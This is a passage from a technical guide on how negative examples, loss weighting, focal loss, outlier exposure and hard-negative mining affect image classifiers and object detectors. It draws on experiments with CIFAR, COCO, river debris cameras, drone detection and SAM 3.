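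Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting partly survived with an L2 penalty, which discourages large numbers in the network's filters. It also survived in a ResNet with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's responses, but vanished when they removed that step. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't preserve it. The effect of a weight of 4 therefore depends on settings developers chose for other reasons.

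When Byrd and Lipton cut the number of cat or dog images, the networks assigned more images, including noise, to the larger class. The effect lasted, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. So although dropping images and weighting them are interchangeable in the formula, they aren't necessarily interchangeable in a deep network.

An experiment with cropped pictures of sea animals fits this. Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025), in *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, trained classifiers to distinguish scallops from sea urchins, sea cucumbers and starfish. Scallops made up only about 3% of the objects, and the other three species served as their negatives. The table gives the results for scallops:

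| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Other species cut to the number of scallops | 66.4% | 96.2% |
| All pictures, rare species drawn more often | 94.6% | 93.4% |

According to the formula, both ways of balancing should have lowered precision, but only cutting examples of the other species did. That method also discarded more than 90% of the negatives, so some of the loss probably comes from having less data rather than from the changed balance.

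### When weights still matter

Few developers train until the effect is gone. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model that developers usually adapt to a new task in three or four epochs. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Some of their image networks needed up to 200 epochs.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied the early phase of training in a small network, using four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced progress by step 70.

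They explain this with a simplified model in which how long it takes to learn a distinction depends on how many examples support it. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the model learns to distinguish the common ones about √R times sooner, or ten times sooner for R = 100. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency roughly cancel this difference but don't change the final state. The simplified model uses a squared loss and no real images, so it explains the order of learning better than it predicts when to stop training a particular detector.

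In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theory of why the effect of weighting fades during training when the model can separate the training data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), follow-up theory suggests that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights change the margin and how well they match the training data to the data the model will be used on.

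The L2 penalty restores the effect of weighting less reliably than the first results suggested. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the penalty restored some of the effect when two CIFAR-10 classes were the same size, but not when the classes were unbalanced, which is when developers most want weights to work.

Weights should keep their effect if the model can't fit every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies one such case, where the developer freezes a trained network and retrains only its last layer on more examples than that layer can fit perfectly. For larger models, it describes changing the margin that the loss requires for each class instead of multiplying the loss. Requiring a wider margin on negatives can still move the decision boundary after the network has fitted every training image.

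So a developer can't rely on the formula to predict how a weight will affect a deep network. The safest course is to measure recall and the FPR on separate images after training, and only then set the threshold.

### Object detectors and focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme imbalance between background and objects in one-stage object detectors, which classify about 100,000 candidate regions per image in a single pass. Only a few of these regions contain an object, so background can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1 or more. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first reduce the candidates to one or two thousand and then typically train on three background regions for each object.

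Most background regions are easy, and each adds only a tiny loss, but 100,000 tiny losses add up. A fixed weight on negatives reduces the loss from easy and hard ones by the same factor. Focal loss instead reduces the loss on each region according to how well the detector already classifies it:

focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ · ln(p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer, and γ controls the strength of the reduction. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, it is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy at p_t = 0.9, but at most 4 times smaller when p_t is 0.5 or less.

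An invented image shows the effect of γ = 2:

| Regions | p_t | Cross-entropy, total | Focal loss, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy background regions | 0.99 | 1,005 | 0.1 |
| 100 hard background regions | 0.1 | 230 | 187 |
| 50 regions with an object | 0.5 | 35 | 9 |

With cross-entropy, 79% of the loss comes from background that the detector already classifies correctly with 99% confidence. With focal loss, that share falls to 0.05%, and hard background regions account for 95% of the loss. Regions with an object still contribute little, though their share rises from 2.7% to 4.4%.

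Lin and colleagues compared the losses on COCO. Their detector had an average precision (AP) of 30.2 with plain cross-entropy, 31.1 with the best fixed weighting, which weighted objects three times as much as background, and 34.0 with focal loss. The best version of focal loss also weighted objects a third as much as background, the reverse of the best fixed weighting. Objects no longer needed extra weight because focal loss had already reduced the weight of easy negatives. Like the earlier COCO results, these scores don't measure the false alarm rate.

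With so many negatives, even the starting values matter. If an untrained detector gives every region a 50% chance of containing an object, 100,000 background regions produce a loss of about 69,000. Training broke down in Lin and colleagues' first attempt. Starting at 1% reduces the loss to about 1,000, and with this change the detector trained normally even with plain cross-entropy.

Focal loss also shifts a model's confidences away from the true probabilities and toward 0.5. With γ = 2, the output that minimises the loss is about 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9, and about 0.3 when it is 0.1. A developer who switches to focal loss should therefore choose the threshold again.

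### The advice to add up to 10%

Every training image for a detector already contains plenty of background, so developers often ask how many images without objects they should add. A common answer is up to 10%. *Tips for Best YOLOv5 Training Results*, a guide from Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, recommends "about 0-10% background images" to reduce false positives. It refers to COCO, where 1,000 images, or 1%, have no objects, but cites no experiment comparing different shares. *Training testing tricks*, part of the documentation for the MMYOLO toolkit, recommends "a certain proportion" without giving a number. It also mentions a setting that controls whether the software filters out images without objects, which is worth checking before training.

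In a forum thread titled *What is the recommended ratio of background images (negative samples)*, a user with 800 positive images had seen both 10% and 50% recommended. A respondent suggested starting with about 5% background images, adding more if many false positives remain, and stopping when the model begins to miss objects. The respondent added that 50% might suit a system that will rarely encounter its target. This advice is based on experience rather than evidence, but a procedure based on measured errors makes more sense than a fixed percentage.

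The right share of negative images depends on what the positive images already show. A detector trained on street scenes gets thousands of regions of road and wall from every picture with a pedestrian, so another empty street adds little. If all the positives are close-ups in which the object fills the frame, the detector gets hardly any examples of the background that will appear in use. A detector for a yard that is usually empty also needs a lower false positive rate than one for a busy crossing, because when objects are rare, false positives make up a larger share of detections.

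Researchers have tried a wide range of shares of negative images. In *YOLO-LAN*, Gupta and Singla (2025) added polyp-free images at 10% and 20% to the training data of a bowel polyp detector. They report that these images, together with stronger image augmentation and a different loss function, can improve detection. An earlier polyp detector they cite used between 2% and 15%.

Wille and colleagues trained a scallop detector with and without the images that contain no scallops, and the results differed greatly. The full training set has 6,671 images and only 1,924 scallops, so at least 70% of its images contain none. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector trained on the full set found 24% of the scallops, and 36% of its boxes were wrong. The detector trained only on images with scallops found 74%, but 76% of its boxes were wrong. For every 100 scallops in the test set, the first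 detector drew about 13 wrong boxes and the second about 230.

Much of this difference could come from the kind of shift in confidence that the odds formula describes. Lowering the first detector's threshold would also have increased its recall and its number of wrong boxes. A comparison at equal recall would show whether the extra images helped the detector distinguish scallops from rocks.

### Floating debris in a river

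Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) tested different shares of negative images in the most detail, in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*. They mounted cameras on the bank of a small river near Strasbourg, released bottles, bags and wood upstream, and trained two YOLO detectors on the images. Glare and eddies can look like floating objects, so they also included images of the empty river and varied their share of the training set from 0% to 40% in steps of 10 percentage points. The empty-river images came from one cloudy day and one sunny day.

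| Detector | Share of empty images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n (small) | 0% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| YOLOv8-n (small) | 20% | 70.4% | 58.2% |
| YOLOv11-m (larger) | 0% | 49.1% | 52.9% |
| YOLOv11-m (larger) | 20% | 70.4% | 63.0% |

Both detectors did best with 20% empty images, twice the usual upper limit. They also produced the fewest false positives at that level, about 340 for the small detector and 360 for the larger one. Precision and recall both rose, which suggests that the empty images helped the detectors distinguish debris from water, because a shift in confidence alone would have raised precision but lowered recall. However, the larger detector did worse on the natural debris class, finding 48% of it with empty images and 60% without them.

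At 30% and 40%, recall fell and false positives rose again. Grimmer and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which a larger share of empty images makes objects rarer in the training data and the detector too conservative. This plausibly explains the lower recall, although every epoch still included all the images with objects, and only their share of each batch shrank.

The extra false positives are likelier to come from a change in the test set than from dilution, which should reduce them by making the detector report debris less readily. The test set contained no empty images in the 0% condition, 148 in the 20% condition and 393 in the 40% condition, so the detectors had increasingly more empty water in which to report debris. This change can't explain the improvement from 0% to 20%, since adding empty images to a test can't remove false positives. But the empty test images came from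 the same two days as the empty training images, so the benefit may be smaller in other weather.

Grimmer and colleagues then kept the 20% share and gave rarer classes more weight in the loss. The larger detector found 83% of natural debris, up from 48%, but its overall precision fell from 70.4% to 59.3%. The weights still had an effect, which fits the earlier findings because training stopped early and included an L2 penalty. The paper describes the result as trading precision for recall, but overall recall also fell, from 63.0% to 59.4%.

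To find the best share of negatives for another camera, a developer can train the detector at several shares, preferably more than once each, and test every version on the same fixed set of images. Comparing false alarms at equal recall then helps distinguish what the detector has learned about the background from a change in its confidence.

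## Which negatives to train on

A negative changes a model only to the extent that the model gets it wrong. For a yes-or-no output trained with cross-entropy, the loss on a negative is −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the object is present. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p. If a pedestrian detector gives a shop-window dummy p = 0.9 and an empty street p = 0.01, the dummy pushes the logit down 90 times as hard.

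Developers can choose from three kinds of negatives. Generated patterns take little effort to make and can't contain an unlabelled pedestrian, but few real images look like them. Ordinary photographs without the object show realistic backgrounds, but p soon falls close to zero on most of them. Hard negatives, which the current model or an earlier version misclassifies as positive, keep p high, but finding them requires a working model and careful label checks.

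### Lowering confidence on noise

A classifier with ten classes has no label for noise, so training needs a different target. Hein and colleagues chose an even split, with 10% for each class. They added a second term to the loss:

loss = average cross-entropy on real images + λ · average of ln(confidence) on noise images

The second term is lowest when the confidence is 1/K, the minimum possible for K classes. They set λ to 1 and filled half of every batch with noise. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels in random order, and the rest were uniform noise. They blurred all the noise images and then stretched the contrast to the full range.

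A stronger version of the method also used the gradient search described earlier, limited to 40 steps, to find the worst case near each noise image. It then trained the network to be less confident about the resulting image. The table gives the FPR95 of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In this test, the search for worst-case noise took 200 steps.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
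|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the same recipe | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched noise | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

Both versions eliminated false positives on noise from the recipe, and neither made the network worse at classifying ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Only the stronger version withstood the search. Both helped a lot with house numbers but not with other photographs. This may be because blurred noise and close-up digits both have large smooth areas, but the experiment didn't test that. A network trained on house numbers benefited more widely. Training with worst-case noise cut its FPR95 from 35% to 14% on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 32% to 1% on classrooms.

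The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so the zeros in the first row don't show how the networks respond to stripes or black frames. The scaling theorem for ReLU networks still applies after this training. Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled and clipped noise, and the share of images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50% for the house-number network.

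### Real photographs as outliers

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a large and varied collection of real images in place of noise. The target is again an even split. The loss on an outlier is

−(1/K) · (ln p_1 + … + ln p_K)

With ten classes, an even split gives a loss of 2.30. An output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. They added half of this loss to the usual loss and continued training finished classifiers for ten more epochs. For the classifiers of house numbers and CIFAR images, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web. For the other two, the outliers came from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000.

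They then tested the classifiers on kinds of images that weren't among the outliers. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, which is the same whichever group counts as positive.

| Familiar images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
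| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Synthetic outliers worked less well. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images with added noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. This is consistent with the results of Hein and colleagues, who used pure noise. A photograph of a dog with added grain still shows a dog, so only the grain marks it as an outlier.

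They also tried a generative network that produces images close to the boundaries between classes. It raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Further training with real outliers then raised these figures to 97.2% and 77.9%. The final figures include any benefit from the generated images, but the second gains were much larger than the first.

The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected unfamiliar images with an average precision of 78.5% when trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures made almost no difference.

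The house-number classifier became better at rejecting emojis and noise after training with natural photographs as outliers, so the outliers didn't have to resemble the test images. At the threshold that catches 95% of Gaussian noise images, the share of real house numbers it wrongly rejected fell from 5.4% to zero. A developer may therefore be able to train on photographs and keep all the patterns for testing, though this classifier made few errors on noise to begin with.

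In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight. The classifier got better at detecting the hardest outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise, so pattern tests are worth repeating after any training that concentrates on hard negatives.

### Object-free photographs for a detector

Goswami (2020), in *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection*, tried both photographs and patterns as negatives for a Faster R-CNN object detector already trained on the COCO categories. Goswami selected 21 classes, including dogs, cars, trees and parts of the human body, and trained two versions of the detector further on photographs from the Open Images collection. The first version used 77,429 images that contain at least one of these objects. The second used those images plus 79,112 labelled as containing none. More than half of the 37,306 test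 images also had none of the objects, so the test could reveal false positives.

Precision rose in 19 of the 21 classes with the extra images. Recall rose in ten and fell in eleven. The table shows four of the classes:

| Class | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20.5% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Human eye | 24.2% | 48.9% | 43.4% | 49.8% |
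| Human arm | 20.4% | 31.3% | 48.6% | 39.4% |
| Woman | 15.8% | 14.3% | 78.8% | 84.9% |

For every 100 dogs in the test images, the first detector drew about 360 wrong "dog" boxes and the second about 110, with almost the same recall. Lower confidence overall could explain the change for arms, but not for eyes, where precision and recall both rose.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Goswami found missing labels in the collection, so some of the "empty" images probably contain the objects, and any with unlabelled arms taught the detector to ignore arms. The version with the extra images trained for seven epochs and the other for eight. If an epoch means one pass through the data, the first processed about 1.1 million images and the second 0.6 million, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. Goswami also appears to have trained each version only once.

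Training on the object-free images alone made the detector miss more and more objects. Goswami started from the version trained on images with objects and measured the results every 100 iterations. After 100, precision for dogs had jumped to 71%, but recall had fallen from 93% to 50%. After 200, the detector found no dogs, and after 300 it found nothing in 13 of the 21 classes.

Perfect labels would probably lead to the same result, although Goswami suspects the missing labels caused it. If no training image contains an object, the detector can bring its classification loss close to zero by detecting nothing. Even a short round of extra training therefore needs positives as well as negatives.

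Training on a single uniform grey image caused no such collapse. Between iterations 100 and 300, recall changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in every class. Images of random coloured pixels gave similar results. A detector can learn to report no objects in a grey image without changing how it responds to photographs, and it has almost nothing to learn from the image if it already reports none.

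The grey image didn't reduce false positives on photographs either. Precision fell slightly further in every class between iterations 100 and 300. Goswami didn't measure how the detector responded to grey frames, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with a covered lens.

### Collecting the model's own mistakes

Hard-negative mining uses a model's false positives as its next training material. The developer repeats a loop:

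1. Train the model on positives and a random selection of negatives.
2. Run it on a large collection of images without the object.
3. Collect every image or region in which it reports the object.
4. Check the labels, and correct any image that does contain the object.
5. Add the rest to the training set as negatives, keep the positives, and train again.

The method goes back to face detectors of the 1990s and pedestrian detectors of the 2000s. Their developers trained a first version on random patches, scanned whole photographs with it to find false detections, and then trained again with those detections added to the training set.

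The invented pedestrian detector from the section on test sets shows how mining changes the mix of negatives. On 10,000 random negatives, it raises 130 false alarms, 40 of them on dummies and statues. Dummies and statues make up only 1% of the negatives but 31% of the false alarms, so they would also make up 31% of the training examples added by mining.

According to *From Points to Targets* (2026), online hard example mining, a method from 2016, selects the examples with the highest loss during training, which avoids a separate search. Focal loss has a similar aim but gives easy examples less weight instead of leaving them out.

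Developers can also anticipate some of the mistakes. Recent drone detection datasets commonly include birds, which *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) attributes to their similarity to drones in size, outline and flight path. Some also include aeroplanes and helicopters.

Other mistakes are harder to predict. For a system that tracks people from a drone, *Moving Like a Human* (2026) used clips of swaying plants, shimmering water and moving shadows as negatives. It trained on 640 of these clips and kept another 150, from separate videos, to test for false positives. According to the paper, these negatives had a disproportionate effect on the final false positive rate, though the number of clips alone doesn't show how large that effect was.

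### Hard negative phrases in SAM 3

For a model that accepts text prompts, a hard negative can be a phrase instead of an image. To train SAM 3, Carion and colleagues had a language model propose phrases for objects that weren't in the picture but that the current version of SAM 3 would probably mark anyway. People, and later AI models trained on their decisions, checked that the objects were absent. The researchers then retrained SAM 3 and searched for new mistakes, updating it 13 times over two phases of the project.

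To measure the effect, they trained smaller versions of the model with different numbers of hard negative phrases per image:

| Hard negative phrases per image | MCC for presence | Localization score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The MCC again covers only whether the named object is in the image. The first five phrases account for 0.18 of its total gain of 0.24, and the last 15 add 0.01. The localization score combines precision and recall in marking objects, using only phrases for objects that are present. That score hardly changed, so the model seems to have become better at rejecting phrases without missing many more objects.

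The test set also contains hard negative phrases, so it closely matches the training data. The gain might be smaller for absent objects that a model can reject more easily, such as a giraffe in a picture of a kitchen.

Checking negatives is a large part of the work. In a trial with detailed food names, people took an average of 30 seconds to verify a negative phrase. When AI models did the first checks, the average fell to 6 seconds of human work.

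*Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) generates negative phrases without searching for a model's mistakes. Some phrases name a plausible but absent object, such as a wine glass on a dinner table without one. Others give a real object the wrong property, such as "wooden chair" for a metal chair. A language model then checks that nothing in the image fits the phrase. The paper's dataset has as many negative phrases as positive ones (106,000), and a third of the examples in the last phase of training were negative. The check also removes phrases for absent objects that the language model mistakenly detects, so its errors limit what the trained model can learn.

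### A separate score for presence

SAM 3 computes one number for whether the named object is anywhere in the image, the presence score, and multiplies it by a separate score for each candidate object:

final score = P(the object is in the image) · P(this candidate matches, if the object is in the image)

The model keeps candidates with a final score of at least 0.5. If the presence score is 0.4, it rejects every candidate, even one whose own score is 1. Separating the two scores is useful because deciding whether a wine glass is on the table may depend on the whole scene, while drawing its outline depends on a small part of the scene. For a negative phrase, training adjusts only the presence score.

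Carion and colleagues found that adding the presence score raised the MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the localization score from 65.4 to 63.4. Their main measure, the product of the two, rose slightly.

A wrong presence score can hide objects that the rest of the model has found. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) gave SAM 3 photographs of hidden animals with the prompt "camouflaged object". The model detected something in only 2% of the images. The area shared by its output and the animals, divided by the total area the two covered, was 0.01. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, this ratio rose to 0.47.

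The wording of the prompt alone sometimes caused this. In a collection of images with glass objects, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "glass" in 93% of the images and "see-through object" in 1%. A recall test should therefore include rare and indirect wordings as well as common nouns. The experiments don't show whether hard negatives caused the low presence scores.

Always setting the presence score to 1 would prevent the model from reporting that an object is absent. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate component to estimate presence, using images checked for the absence of the named object. They kept this training from changing the features the model uses to locate objects. Without that protection, results were worse on 8 of 15 test sets.

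### Easy and hard negatives for small drones

Son and colleagues compared easier and harder negatives for their drone detector. They ranked 15,596 thermal frames without a drone by local contrast, which is how strongly the most conspicuous spot stands out from its surroundings. Within each video, they kept the easiest 25%, 50% or 75% of the frames, the hardest 25%, 50% or 75%, or all of them. They repeated the kept frames to restore the original number, so the total weight of negatives stayed the same. They trained three networks on each of the seven mixes.

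The measure was the share of frames with a drone in which the network's strongest response was within 16 pixels of the drone's centre. The averages for the seven mixes had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, about the same as the 1.7 points for repeated training on a single mix. Son and colleagues conclude that these small differences don't show that any mix is better.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because each mix's result is an average over three networks. If the mix made no difference, these averages should vary by only about 1.0 points (1.7/√3). They varied by 1.6, which is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The choice of negatives may therefore have had a small effect, but three networks per mix were too few to confirm it.

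The experiment also can't show whether hard-negative mining works. It measured performance only on frames with a drone, so it didn't count false alarms on empty frames, where negatives should help most. And the "hard" frames were those with a conspicuous spot, whether or not a network had mistaken the spot for a drone.

The variety of scenes had a much clearer effect. Networks trained on 2,756 labelled frames from 65 videos, half of them without a drone, located the drone in 53% of frames. Networks trained on about as many frames from only seven to eleven videos located it in 24% to 32%. This comparison changed the positives as well as the negatives, but it agrees with the finding that varied outliers work better than uniform ones.

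Son and colleagues made extra positives by pasting small patches with drones into empty frames. A network could have learned to detect the pasting instead of the drone, so they also pasted patches of plain background into other empty frames and labelled those as negatives. Negative training photographs should likewise come from the same cameras as the positives, so that the network cannot learn to tell them apart by camera.

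### Mislabelled negatives and lost recall

Hard-negative mining picks out labelling mistakes along with the model's mistakes, because a good detector reports the objects that the labels missed. Let c be the share of "negative" images that contain the object, R the detector's recall and f its false positive rate on truly empty images. The share of collected images that contain the object is then

c·R / (c·R + (1 − c)·f)

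Suppose 1% of the images have a wrong label, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. About 48% of the collected "hard negatives" then contain the object. If the first round of mining lowers the false positive rate to 0.2% but the wrong labels remain, 82% of the hard negatives in the next round contain the object. Label checks therefore become more important as the detector improves, because without them the developer would be training it to ignore objects it had correctly found.

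Someone should look at every collected image before it enters the training set. For larger collections, a second detector with a very low threshold can help. *Moving Like a Human* used an older kind of person detector, set to be oversensitive, and also kept people out of the scene during recording. It makes sense to leave doubtful images out of training, since one wrong label can do more harm than one missing negative.

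Labels can also be incomplete within an image. If only one point is labelled on each target, a high response next to that point may belong to the target itself. *From Points to Targets* therefore uses both the position of the labelled points and the difficulty of each pixel to select negatives.

Correctly labelled hard negatives can reduce recall too. A pedestrian detector trained on many shop-window dummies may start to miss people who stand still behind glass. To check for this, the tester needs positives that resemble the new negatives, such as people in shop windows, people carrying coats and people next to statues.

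The tester should run the old and new detectors on the same positives, because this makes small losses easier to confirm. Suppose the old detector finds 950 of 1,000 people and the new one finds 930. If each were tested on a different set of people, the difference could plausibly be chance. With the same images, the tester can count the people that only one detector found. If the new detector misses 30 people that the old one found and finds ten that the old one missed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The tester should then compare the detectors' false positive rates at equal recall.

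### Holding out whole families of patterns

A developer who trains on a pattern can no longer use it to test how the model handles unfamiliar patterns. Generating new images with the same recipe doesn't help. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, the CIFAR-10 network trained on plain noise rejected all new noise images made with the same recipe but accepted 98% of the noise images found by searching near such images.

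The solution is to hold out whole families. Similar families should stay together, because a model trained on vertical stripes has already learned a good deal about horizontal ones. The 17 families in the pattern tests described earlier could form four groups:

| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Blank frames | Black, white, grey, single colour |
| Straight edges | Two kinds of three bands, horizontal stripes, vertical stripes |
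| Sharp noise | Uniform, Gaussian and two-valued noise, shuffled pixels |
| Smooth shapes | Three kinds of smoothed noise, blurred shuffled pixels, blobs |

The developer trains four models, each without one of the groups, and tests each model on the group left out of its training. If all four reject the patterns in those groups, the training method probably works for patterns in general. If only the model trained without blank frames fails, blank frames need to be in the training set, and the results on the other groups don't show how well the model will handle a covered lens. The developer can then train the final model on all four groups and, as a last test, use fine gratings and Gabor patterns, which the set doesn't include.

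Once the developer changes the training because of results on a held-out group of patterns, that group is no longer independent. The next test needs patterns that did not influence that change.

For photographs, the equivalent is to hold out whole videos, cameras or places, since neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. Even then, a few places may not represent a new one. On one of their two datasets, Son and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the drone-free frames from 15 videos would exceed it, but 33% of the drone-free frames from new scenes did.
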